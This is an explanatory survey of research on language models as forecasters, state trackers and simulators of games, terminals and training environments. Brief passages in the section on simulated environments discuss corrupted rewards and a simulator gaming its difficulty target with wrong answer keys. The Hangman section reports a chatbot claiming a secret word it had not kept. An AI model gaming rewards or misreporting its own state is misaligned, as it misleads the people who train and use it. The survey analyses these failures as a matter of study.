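Measurements of a physical system, such as a swinging pendulum, form a series of numbers. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023), Gruver, Finzi and colleagues showed that language models could continue such series without being trained on them. They wrote each value as a string of digits, separated the values with commas, and sampled continuations. For GPT-3 they also put spaces between digits, because GPT-3 would otherwise split 42235630 into the tokens 422, 35 and 630, which hides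 the place value of each digit.

GPT-3 and Llama 2 matched or beat many purpose-built forecasting programs. GPT-4 sometimes did worse than GPT-3, which Gruver and colleagues attribute partly to how GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens and partly to poor estimates of its own uncertainty. They think chat training caused the poor estimates. If they are right, chat training harms forecasts as well as random draws.

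A good forecast doesn't show that a model has found the rule behind the numbers. To test whether it had, Liu, Boullé and colleagues generated data from known rules and compared those rules with the model's probabilities in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024). Their simplest systems were Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

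Take a machine that is either idle (0) or busy (1). If it is busy now, it will be idle at the next step with probability 0.4 and busy with probability 0.6. The researcher gives the model a long record such as `0,0,1,1,0,0,1,` and looks at the next-token probabilities. Suppose the model gives 0.36 to `0`, 0.54 to `1` and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens. Dropping the others and rescaling gives 0.4 and 0.6, which is exactly the true rule for a busy machine. Liu and colleagues measured any mismatch with the Bhattacharyya distance,

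$$D = -\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,\tilde p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the true probability of state $i$ and $\tilde p_i$ is the model's. The distance is zero when the two agree everywhere. Repeating the calculation at each point in the record shows how the error changes as the model sees more data.

To find the probability of a value with several digits, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of its digits, each given the digits before it. For 427, these are the probability of 4 as the first digit, of 2 after 4, and of 7 after 42. If they are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the result is 0.09. Repeating this for every three-digit number gives the full probability curve. Liu and colleagues saved computation by working out the last digits only near the peak of the curve.

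They used this method on the logistic map, a simple model of population growth that behaves chaotically:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t + \epsilon), \qquad f(x) = 3.9\,x(1-x)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small random disturbance. If its typical size is $\sigma$, the next value averages about $f(x_t)$, with a spread of about $\sigma\,|f'(x_t)|$, where $f'(x) = 3.9(1-2x)$ is the slope of $f$. The slope is 3.12 at $x = 0.1$, 1.56 at $x = 0.3$, and zero at $x = 0.5$. So the right forecast is twice as uncertain at 0.1 as at 0.3, and almost certain at 0.5. A model that had learned only how far values usually jump would miss these differences in uncertainty.

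Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, given up to about 1,000 values and no instructions, learned both their average and how their spread varied. For most systems, its error fell roughly as a power of the number of values it had seen. The model had almost certainly not memorised the data, since there are about $10^{3000}$ possible sequences of 1,000 three-digit numbers. Even the 70-billion-parameter version could only learn Markov chains with up to nine states.

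### Simulation or pattern completion

Liu and colleagues' comparisons allow a more modest reading than the claim in their title that the model learns "governing principles". For the Markov chains, the model's error fell about as fast as that of a bigram model, which counts how often each state has followed each other state. For the logistic map, the model's error resembled that of a small neural network trained to predict each value from the one before.

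A model can learn a Markov chain well by counting transitions. When the transition probabilities are themselves random, there is no deeper rule to learn than a correct table of them. Experiments on these chains therefore can't distinguish a model that simulates the process from one that completes patterns.

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, tested a forecasting program that contains no physics. It takes the last few values of a record, finds the earlier stretch that most resembles them, and copies whatever came next. They compared it with six networks trained to forecast numerical series, using 135 chaotic systems with 20 random starting points each. Copying gave more accurate forecasts than any of the networks and better reproduced the systems' long-run behaviour. One of the networks, Chronos, often seemed to be copying too.

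Copying also explains why the error falls as the record grows, because a longer record is more likely to contain a close match to the present state. If $L$ past states are spread over a shape with $d$ dimensions, the distance to the nearest one shrinks roughly as $L^{-1/d}$. With two dimensions, a record four times as long halves the distance. Zhang and Gilpin link the rate of improvement to the system's dimension in this way and reproduce the kind of power law that Liu and colleagues had found in Llama 2.

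Zhang and Gilpin's tests do not show that Llama 2 copies, because the six networks were trained on numerical series, not text. They argue for a connection through induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of what followed it. A language model needs these for ordinary text, and several together could carry out the copying strategy. But copying the single best match gives one forecast and no probabilities, so Llama 2 would have to combine many past cases to produce the spread it learned for the noisy logistic map.

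Only a test for which the two explanations predict different outputs can distinguish them. A test could give the model a record from the logistic map and then state in words that the constant changes from 3.9 to 3.5. A copying program would continue the old pattern, whereas a model that applied the rule would change its forecast at once. Changing the Python version in a terminal's setup text would be a similar test. A test could also state the rule without giving a record, so that there is nothing to copy.

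Gu and colleagues ran an experiment like that, although they were studying randomness. A pseudo-random number generator is a short program that turns a starting number, the seed, into digits that look random. The researchers gave models the program and a seed, but no way to run code, and asked for the digit it would produce. Qwen3-8B was right 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The models worked through the program in their written reasoning. These results are much better evidence that a model is simulating a process than a good forecast from a long record would be, because similar seeds give unrelated digits, so a model can't infer the answer from similar examples. When the program had to generate two random numbers in turn to draw from a bell curve, the intermediate values became very large, and the models made multiplication mistakes.

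## Tests for state that is never written down

A prompt that includes a random-number generator's seed contains everything needed to work out the next digit, but many simulated processes depend on state that the text leaves out. A user can explore a text adventure whose map nobody has drawn, list a directory without opening the files, or ask a chatbot to think of a secret word. An ordinary game program, a real disk and a person would all store the missing details, but a language model may have nowhere to put them.

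### What passes from one token to the next

Chat software usually saves time by storing the values that a transformer's layers have computed from the text so far, but these values add no information to the text. Only the sampling of tokens is random, so if the software deleted the values and ran the model on the same text again, it would get the same ones, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of a word and writes nothing else. Two conversations with identical wording produce the same internal values, so nothing inside the model can distinguish a game where the word is "planet" from one where it is "puzzle". Unless the wording leads the model to the same word every time, the model has not chosen a word yet.

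In reasoning mode, a model can write the secret word in a scratchpad that the user doesn't see, and the word stays on record for as long as the software keeps that text. But standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning after each reply, as Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*.

### Revealing the object several times

Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions shows the effect without special equipment. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of an object, and its answers imply that the object is not alive, fits in one hand, is made of metal and belongs in a kitchen. The user gives up and asks what it was, and the chatbot names a whisk. The user regenerates the reply twice and gets a tin opener, then a teaspoon. All three fit every answer, but a player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

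Shanahan and colleagues describe the chatbot as maintaining a set of possible objects that shrinks with each answer. They present this as an argument and report no trials. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the game and compares it to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version", in which the questions gradually create the object.

Getting different objects shows that the model had not settled on one. Even if it names a whisk all five times, it may not have chosen the object in advance, because it might tend to name a whisk after those four answers. A user could learn more by also asking for the reveal before any questions. If the chatbot usually names a piano then, but a whisk after the four answers, the answers probably influenced which object it named.

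### Choosing late can look like choosing early

A host who never chooses a word can still, in principle, run a fair guessing game. Suppose the possible words are "cat", "cow" and "dog", and a host who chose one at the start would pick each with probability 1/3. The player asks whether the word contains a "c". A host without a word can say yes with probability 2/3, because two of the three words contain one. If the host says yes and the player then asks about "a", the host can say yes with probability 1/2. The game ends at "cat" with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as if the host had picked the word first.

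The same calculation works for any number of questions:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Here $y_k$ is the answer to question $k$, and the player's questions are held fixed. If a model gets every probability on the right side correct, each possible game occurs as often as it would with a host who has a real secret. No player could tell the two apart from a single game, and the difference appears only if someone goes back and tries another branch.

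A host in a word-guessing game can answer consistently without having chosen a secret word, but each answer is harder to work out, because the host must consider every word that still fits instead of checking just one. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it may well give an answer that rules out every remaining word.

### Ten questions about one number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, measured this with a very short game. The user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, a scripted reply confirms that it has one, and the user asks whether the number is, say, 4. The researchers asked about each number in 200 separate conversations. If the model always has exactly one number in mind and answers truthfully, its rates of "yes" must add up to 1:

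$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“is it } i\text{?”}) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{the number is } i) = 1$$

They tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025, including these:

| Model | Sum of the "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1.085 |
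| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

A sum of 0 means that the model answered "no" for every number in every conversation. This resembles the mistake many models made with biased coins, since "no" is the best guess for any one number and is right nine times out of ten.

The good result for the August version of GPT-4o in the table is mostly luck. With numbers from 1 to 3, its acceptance rates added up to 2.18, so it accepted more than two of the three numbers on average. With only 1 and 2, it denied both every time. With numbers from 1 to 20, the rates added up to 0.08.

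Even if the probabilities of a yes summed to exactly 1, that would not prove that the model had a number, because a model with no number could answer yes to each of the ten questions 10% of the time. The test can therefore rule out a fixed, truthfully reported number, but it can't confirm one. It directly measures distributional fidelity.

### Longer games

A longer game can show whether a model's answers contradict each other. Huang and colleagues asked two models to think of an object, then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with familiar things. A model contradicted itself if no object could fit all its answers, for example if it said the object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o reached the end without a contradiction in 27 of 200 games.

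The researchers blame the contradictions mainly on the missing object. Their follow-up tests suggest other causes as well, because GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games when they told it which object it had and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on.

Their last test resembles a card trick. The model has to think of four numbers and rearrange them without writing them down. If it picks 4, 9, 2, 6, repeating the list gives 4, 9, 2, 6, 4, 9, 2, 6, and moving the first number to the end gives 9, 2, 6, 4, 9, 2, 6, 4. If the model then moves the first three numbers anywhere into the middle, the list must begin and end with 4. The model sets aside the first 4, and the remaining steps discard everything except the last 4. The number left over should equal the one set aside, whichever four numbers the model chose.

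Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B named matching numbers in 39 of 150 trials, and no other model with reported results did so in more than 20. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 improved from 4 trials to 48. The reasoning models ranged from 54 for o4-mini to all 150 for DeepSeek-R1, with o3-mini at 145.

DeepSeek-R1 could have got its perfect score without remembering four numbers. The earlier replies were scripted, so it could have chosen the numbers when the final question arrived and then worked through the steps in writing. Any answer that names the same number twice also counts as correct, so a model that recognised the trick could answer correctly without working through the steps.

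### Hangman in separate branches

In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows a blank for each letter, and the player guesses letters. Baldelli and colleagues made the model the host and let a simple program make a few guesses, then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, either the revealed word or another word that fitted the game equally well. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected every other candidate and had not given the word away earlier.

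They also used a medical version, in which the model has a hidden illness and a student asks about symptoms. They tested four openly released models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 50 runs in each condition. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the four.

| What the model can read besides the conversation | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
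| nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| facts that a memory program saved from the conversation | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| all of its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| a short private note, rewritten after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The four memory programs in the second row mostly failed because they store the contents of the conversation, which don't include the secret. In one example, a program had saved the player's guesses and the number of lives, but not the secret word. The private note from a successful run included the line "Secret word" followed by "planet". Such notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the number needed to keep all the reasoning.

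Giving a model a place to write the secret is not enough if the model doesn't use it. In another version of the test, the smaller Qwen3 model decided when to update its note and passed only 6% to 12% of the Hangman runs. It passed 76% to 92% when a fixed step updated the note every turn. In the medical game, it passed at most 20% of runs with any kind of note. It often failed that game by naming the illness too early, at least when it had no note.

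The models without private memory failed in different ways. The smaller GPT-OSS model tended to deny every candidate, including the word it had revealed in another branch. In Hangman, the larger one often confirmed several words.

### What the impossibility proof covers

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model restricted to the public conversation can both leave more than one secret possible and stay consistent with the secret. Suppose a Hangman player has wrongly guessed "s" and "r", and six blanks remain. "Planet" and "puzzle" both fit. If the player now guesses "z", the right answer is no for "planet" and yes for "puzzle". The conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probability of answering yes must be the same too, and it can't always be right for both words.

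This proof rules out only a secret that varies from game to game while the conversation stays the same. A model that always chose "planet" after the same opening would be perfectly consistent, and the player would still have to work out the word. The larger GPT-OSS model revealed "planet" more often than any other word, but it passed only 12% of the Hangman runs without private memory, so its answers evidently did not always fit that word.

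In November 2025, the researchers tried Hangman in three commercial chatbots, running on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three claimed to have a word and answered the first guess. Gemini's interface showed a summary of its reasoning, in which it chose "GALAXY". When the player asked about the letter "A", the new reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no "A". The companies have since released newer models. A chatbot that keeps its reasoning between turns could avoid this failure.

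Gemini suggested printing a hash of the word at the start of the next game. The player could then check the word afterwards, but Gemini would still have to store the word somewhere, because it couldn't practically recover it from the hash. A reversible code, which Shanahan and colleagues mention, could both store the word and let the player check it afterwards, as long as the player doesn't decode it during the game.

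### Maps, files and patients

A hidden map or an unread file has the same status as the secret word. If someone makes several copies of the earlier terminal session and runs `cat notes.txt` in each, the file will probably have different contents each time, all of which may be consistent with the rest of the session.

Suppose a player in a text adventure has been told that a treasure lies behind exactly one of three doors. The player saves the game and opens a different door in each of three copies. In an ordinary game, the player finds the treasure in exactly one copy. A language model running the game might put it behind all three doors because finding treasure makes a good story, or behind none because searching for it also makes a good story. Huang and colleagues' calculation applies here too. Over many saved games, the rates at which the three doors reveal the treasure should add up to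 1.

Someone who plays only one copy may never notice that the hidden state isn't fixed, and may not mind. The problem matters more when the user is supposed to work out the hidden state by reasoning. A medical student who questions a simulated patient expects the symptoms to come from one illness. If the model makes up each answer separately, the symptoms may fit no illness, and the student may blame their own reasoning.

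The remedy that worked in Hangman also applies to game maps and files. A program can have the model generate the map or file at the start, store it privately and include it in every later prompt. This takes more computation than generating details as needed, since the player may never visit most of the map, and it prevents contradictions only if the model follows the stored copy.

### Probes and interventions

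Other state can be worked out from the text even if no output has shown it. For example, after a program has swapped the values of five variables several times, the code determines the value of one of them, `a`, even if the program hasn't printed it. Researchers can check whether the network has computed that value by examining its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer calculates for each token.

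A probe is a small classifier that tries to read the state from those activations. The researchers leave the language model unchanged, run it on many texts whose true state they know, and record the activations $h$ at one layer. They then train the probe to predict the state from $h$ and test it on new texts. A linear probe calculates a score for each possible state $s$ and picks the highest:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s\,(w_s \cdot h + b_s)$$

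Training changes only the weights $w_s$ and $b_s$. Andreas used a linear classifier like this to identify the kind of author behind an invented encyclopedia entry.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network might not use it. Testing that requires an intervention, which changes the activations and looks for a change in the output. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used a method called activation patching. It can be illustrated with the swap program from the discussion of theorems, which should print 4. If its first swap were `a, d = d, a` instead, it would print 1. The researcher runs the model on the altered program but copies in some activations from the original run. The effect is

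$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}}$$

where $D$ is the log probability of 4 minus the log probability of 1. A result near 1 means that the copied activations restored the original answer, so the network was using something in them. A result near 0 means that copying them made no difference.

### State that networks do represent

Several early studies found state inside language models. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas used probes on models that had processed descriptions of changing situations, including text adventures, and partly recovered the condition of the objects described. Othello-GPT, a transformer from 2022, was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its developers could read the position of the pieces from its activations, and when they changed the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted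 moves changed to match. Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a model on small programs that steer a robot around a grid, and used probes to recover the programs' intermediate states.

These results made it implausible that such models only memorise which words tend to follow which, but they didn't show how a network computes the state. To investigate this, Li, Guo and Andreas trained transformers to output the arrangement of several objects after each shuffle in a series. They considered several methods that a network might use, each of which would produce a different pattern of probe results.

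With 16 shuffles, a network that applied one per layer would have got through three by its third layer, so a probe reading the arrangement from that layer would be right at 3 of the 16 positions. A network that used the pairing shortcut described earlier would have covered eight, so the probe would be right at 8.

The trained networks all relied on combining shuffles in this way. Some did only this, while others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then combined shuffles to identify the correct one among those left. The second method sometimes did worse on long sequences. Which method a network learned depended largely on chance, although Li and colleagues could influence it with an intermediate training task.

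They found no evidence that the networks simulated the shuffles one at a time, as a person would by writing down each arrangement in order. Much of what the networks calculated was the combined effect of several consecutive shuffles, whatever the starting arrangement. This bears on the dispute over janus's essay because the networks reached correct states without updating an internal copy of the world step by step.

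The networks in that study were trained with the correct arrangement given after every shuffle, which ordinary text rarely provides. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) wrote the shuffles as interpreter sessions that revealed the state only through occasional `print` commands. Transformers still failed, but recurrent networks designed to track state did well.

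Written reasoning helps some large models with this problem but not others. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested models on documents that describe 1,000 events in which people or things swap rooms. By reasoning alone, three of ten models got all five documents right, while five models got at most one. According to the paper, models usually read a single event correctly but have difficulty combining the events.

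### Good directions from an impossible map

A network can also represent part of the state and still have a poor model of how the process works. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. It would get an almost perfect score on a test that checks only for legal moves.

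Their alternative is based on a theorem from the 1950s by Myhill and Nerode. Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both, and to different states if some continuation is possible after only one. A model that tracks the state should follow the same rule. A simulated terminal, for instance, should treat these two histories alike in later commands that depend only on the files:

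- The user writes 7 to `a.txt`.
- The user writes 7 to `b.txt`, then renames it `a.txt`.

The researchers trained transformers on taxi journeys through Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between pairs of places, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the streets.

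| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current junction | Continuations agree when the state is the same | Differences found when the states differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no network was perfect. All three networks seem to have learned the city's layout by the first two measures, but on the third, even the best of them often treated two partial routes that reached the same junction, and had the same final destination, as if they allowed different continuations.

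The researchers then drew a street map from the directions given by the network trained on random walks. To fit those directions, the map had to include impossible streets, such as some labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

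The faulty maps led to bad directions after detours. The network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of journeys, but for only about two-thirds when a detour replaced 1% of its turns. The network trained on random walks handled detours much better. This weakness would also matter in a simulated terminal, because most users don't follow the sessions in the training data exactly.

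An Othello model trained on tournament games did badly on the new measures, while one trained on artificial games did well, although older tests had rated them about the same. The researchers also gave large language models logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but it scored only 21% on a test of whether it treated later clues the same way after two sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible. The best model on this test, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 53%.

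These measures need a rule for which continuations count as possible, because a model gives some probability to almost every token. The researchers counted a continuation as possible if each of its tokens had a probability above 1%, and they also tried other rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that avoids such sensitive thresholds.

### An orbit without Newton's law

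Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a network would carry over to a new task. They trained a transformer on the simulated positions of planets in millions of solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in later positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to

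$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and $r$ is the distance between them. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have adapted easily. Instead, its predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula to describe them found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even include the distance.

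This shows that excellent predictions need not come from a general physical law. It is weaker evidence about what the network could have learned, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. Training only on positions therefore does little to make a network infer that mass, which it needs to calculate the force. But the missing mass doesn't explain why the formulas changed from one set to the next.

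The same study suggests that a network may learn only as much of the state as it needs to predict the next step. When the researchers trained Othello models to draw the board, the drawing was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. Similarly, a model simulating a computer might track the contents of the disk only well enough to produce the next line of output, and a command typed an hour later could expose the errors.

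### What a probe can and cannot find

The taxi networks show that a successful probe can be misleading. In all three, a linear probe identified the correct junction more than 90% of the time, so the networks encoded it. But the probe tested one fact at a time, not whether the network treated two routes to that junction alike.

A probe's result also depends on what the researcher looks for. Probes for an Othello board work differently depending on whether the researcher labels the pieces as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several descriptions of the state can be read from the same activations, a probe can't show which one the network uses. Interventions help, but they too test particular changes. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* mentions work arguing that the board found by linear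 probes affects what an Othello model does, and other work that found such models' picture of the game to be fragmented, though both could be right.

No probe could find the secret object in a game of twenty questions before the model reveals it. If the model regenerates its reply from just before the reveal, it will sometimes name a whisk and sometimes a teaspoon, but the preceding text is the same each time, so the activations are too. A probe would therefore give the same answer every time and be wrong whenever the model named something else. A network can track every swap in a program and still have no fixed secret object, because the code determines the value of `a`, while nothing before the reveal determines the object.

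The activations could, however, contain the probabilities of the possible objects. Shai and colleagues reported a similar result in 2024, using small transformers trained on the output of simple random processes with hidden states. A linear calculation on the activations recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state. In a game of twenty questions, a network like that might give 40% to a whisk and 25% to a teaspoon just before the reveal. If sampling then produces "whisk", the word becomes part of the text, and the network has a definite object to track from then on.

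## Evidence from simulated environments in use

The experiments so far compared a simulation with the process it imitates, but people who use simulations usually judge them by their effects. A simulated office is useful if an agent trained in it does better in a real one, and a simulated server works as a decoy if an intruder continues to interact with it. Neither effect requires every output to be accurate. Accuracy matters much more when nobody asked for a simulation, such as when a chatbot reports the result of a program that never ran.

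### Training agents in a simulated office

Reinforcement learning takes a very large number of attempts at tasks, and each attempt needs an environment that responds to the agent. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, replaced the environment with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in a system called Simia. The prompt gives o4-mini a description of the tools, the format of their replies, a sample session and the history so far. The model then writes the reply to each tool call. At the end, the agent gets a reward of 1 if o4-mini judges that it completed the task, and 0 otherwise.

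Much of the simulated content is invented. In one example, an agent asks a booking system for a customer's details, which the sample session doesn't contain. The simulator flags the omission in its reasoning, then generates a plausible email address, home address and date of birth. An agent learning to change a booking only needs a reply in the right format that agrees with the rest of the session, so the customer's date of birth doesn't have to be real.

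Li and colleagues tested this with OfficeBench, a set of tasks in office software. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks that use one application, then tested it in the real environment on tasks that use two or three.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| copying simulated sessions | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| the same, then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
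| the same, then reinforcement learning in the simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Judging from the percentages, the two test sets contained about 51 and 55 tasks. The simulation's lead over the real environment is therefore about two tasks in one set and three in the other, which could easily be chance. The result supports the claim that the simulation trained the agent about as well as the real software did, but not the claim that it trained the agent better.

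A simulator's feedback can be more useful to a learner than the real software's, though, even when it wrongly predicts what the software would print. In one logged case, the agent made a mistake for which OfficeBench returned a short, fixed failure message. The simulator's message explained that the requested time overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent adjusted its plan and eventually succeeded.

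Li and colleagues also had GPT-5 and o4-mini write complete sessions for smaller models to copy. With equal amounts of data, models trained on these sessions matched models trained on real sessions fairly closely on two benchmarks and did better on a third. This is weaker evidence about simulated environments, because GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the agent's actions as well as the environment's replies. Some of the benefit may come from copying a stronger agent.

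### Useful errors and harmful ones

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes four ways a simulation can differ from the real environment: what the agent observes, which actions work, how the state changes, and what earns a reward. The message about the lunch break was a difference in observation. A wrong reward is much more dangerous. If o4-mini counted a task as complete when the meeting still clashed with another one, training would make such clashes more common. Liu and colleagues similarly warn in *EnvSimBench* that agents trained in hallucinated environments may be learning from corrupted rewards. Testing the agent in real software guards against this, because an agent that had only learned to earn rewards from o4-mini should do badly there.

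A simulator can also help by choosing what the agent practises. In *GenEnv*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a simulator to write tasks that the agent solves about half the time. If the agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its attempts at a batch of tasks, the simulator's reward is

$$R = \exp\!\big(-\beta(\hat p - 0.5)^2\big)$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly the reward falls on either side of one half. The reason for this target is that reinforcement learning works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. The variance of a success-or-failure reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time and zero when it always succeeds. A task that the agent always solves, or never solves, teaches it almost nothing.

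An agent with 7 billion parameters improved from 14.2% to 54.5% on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and from 14.3% to 16.6% on a travel-planning test. The ALFWorld scores count single steps rather than completed tasks. Guo and colleagues also compared their method with training on a fixed set of tasks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Their agent scored 0.458 on a validation set, while an agent trained on 3.3 times as much Gemini data scored 0.438. These comparisons are with other synthetic data and other models, so they don't show how the method compares with practice in the real environments.

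The formula depends only on how often the agent succeeds, so a hard task and an easy one with a wrong answer key can get the same value. A simulator could lower the success rate to 50% by making half of its answer keys wrong.

### A more useful simulator that makes more of some errors

Most language models write from left to right, so they have to fill in the early fields of a database record before the later ones. A masked diffusion model starts with blank positions and fills them in over several rounds, not necessarily in order. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) illustrates this with a delivery that has to arrive on a given date. The model picks the depot first, then uses it to fill in the type of service and the fee, which come earlier in the record.

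Deshpande trained a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and an ordinary one with 27 billion on the same records of agents at work. Each model served as the simulator for training three small agents in three environments that were not in those records. In all nine combinations of agent and environment, agents trained with the diffusion model did better in the real environment than those trained with the ordinary one, by 5.3 percentage points on average. On ALFWorld, the smallest agent improved from 5.7% to 53.6% with the diffusion model and to about 48% with the ordinary one, so most of its gain came from training in simulation rather than from the choice of simulator.

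During training, the agent attempted each task several times, and it learned nothing from a group of attempts that all earned the same reward. This happened in 47.3% of groups with the ordinary simulator and 34.6% with the diffusion simulator. Guo and colleagues sought the same advantage by adjusting the difficulty of the tasks.

The two simulators made different kinds of error:

| Share of turns in which the simulator | Diffusion | Ordinary |
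|---|---|---|
| mentions something that is not in the environment | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| repeats results when it should show the next page | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| corrupts a unique identifier | 2.9% | 0.6% |

The diffusion simulator trained better agents even though it was several times more likely to corrupt an identifier. Both simulators became less reliable as sessions went on. The diffusion simulator's pass rate on automatic checks of the state fell from 96.8% in the first five turns to 91.7% after turn 25, and the ordinary simulator's fell from 96.1% to 89.4%. Four hired raters gave 100 of the diffusion simulator's outputs an average of 4.75 out of 5 for realism and 4.25 for correctness. They noticed that once a tool had returned an error, the simulator tended to keep returning errors, much as ChatGPT's imagined terminal kept printing the wrong folder in 2022.

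Deshpande works for Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and so has an interest in a good result. The dataset and training code are public, so others can check the comparison.

### Rare failures on request

A real service may fail only once in a thousand requests, so an agent that trains on it gets little practice at recovering from failures. A prompt can set how often a simulator fails. In experiments reported in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team instructed its larger simulator to produce occasional errors, incomplete results, and batches in which some operations succeeded and others failed.

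The team tested its agents on two benchmarks of real software tools. Tool Decathlon covers 32 applications, and MCPMark has 127 tasks that take many steps.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| before training in simulation | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| after training in ordinary simulation | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| after training in simulation with special instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Ordinary simulation helped little or not at all, and the score on Tool Decathlon fell slightly. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this can happen because an agent can learn habits that work only in the simplified world where it trained. The team itself attributes the result to the simulator having too little information to give faithful replies.

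That explanation complicates the case for rare failures. The special instructions injected errors, but they also described the final state a successful agent should reach. The improvement may have come partly from this extra information, which would make the simulator more accurate, and not only from practice at recovering from errors. Injecting the same errors without describing the final state would help separate these effects.

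Another experiment suggests that the simulator's quality matters. The Qwen Team made 4,000 simulated environments for OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent platform that was absent from the specialised simulator's training data. Agents trained with that simulator improved from 47.9 to 55.0 on the QwenClawBench test, while agents trained with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, as the simulator scored 47.8. An inaccurate simulator can still be useful, but replacing it with a worse one can remove the whole benefit. The team built the simulators, trained the agents and helped create the test, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

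### A search engine without an index

One of the clearest successes comes from simulated search, even though search looks like the worst candidate for simulation because almost everything in the results is external content. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching, but had a language model write the search results. This avoided the fees that a real search engine charges for each request, and training can take hundreds of thousands of requests.

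To make the simulator, they first recorded a model as it used a real search engine. Another model judged each document "useful" if it contained enough information to answer the query and "noisy" if it didn't. They then trained the simulator to write whichever kind of document its prompt asks for. The prompt also contains the question the agent is trying to answer and the correct answer.

Training starts with mostly useful results and gets harder. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability of noisy documents is

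$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m} - 1}{b - 1}\,(p_e - p_s)$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities and $b$ is normally 4. Halfway through training, the fraction is $(2-1)/(4-1)$, so the probability has risen only a third of the way. Most of the increase comes late, after the agent has learned how to search.

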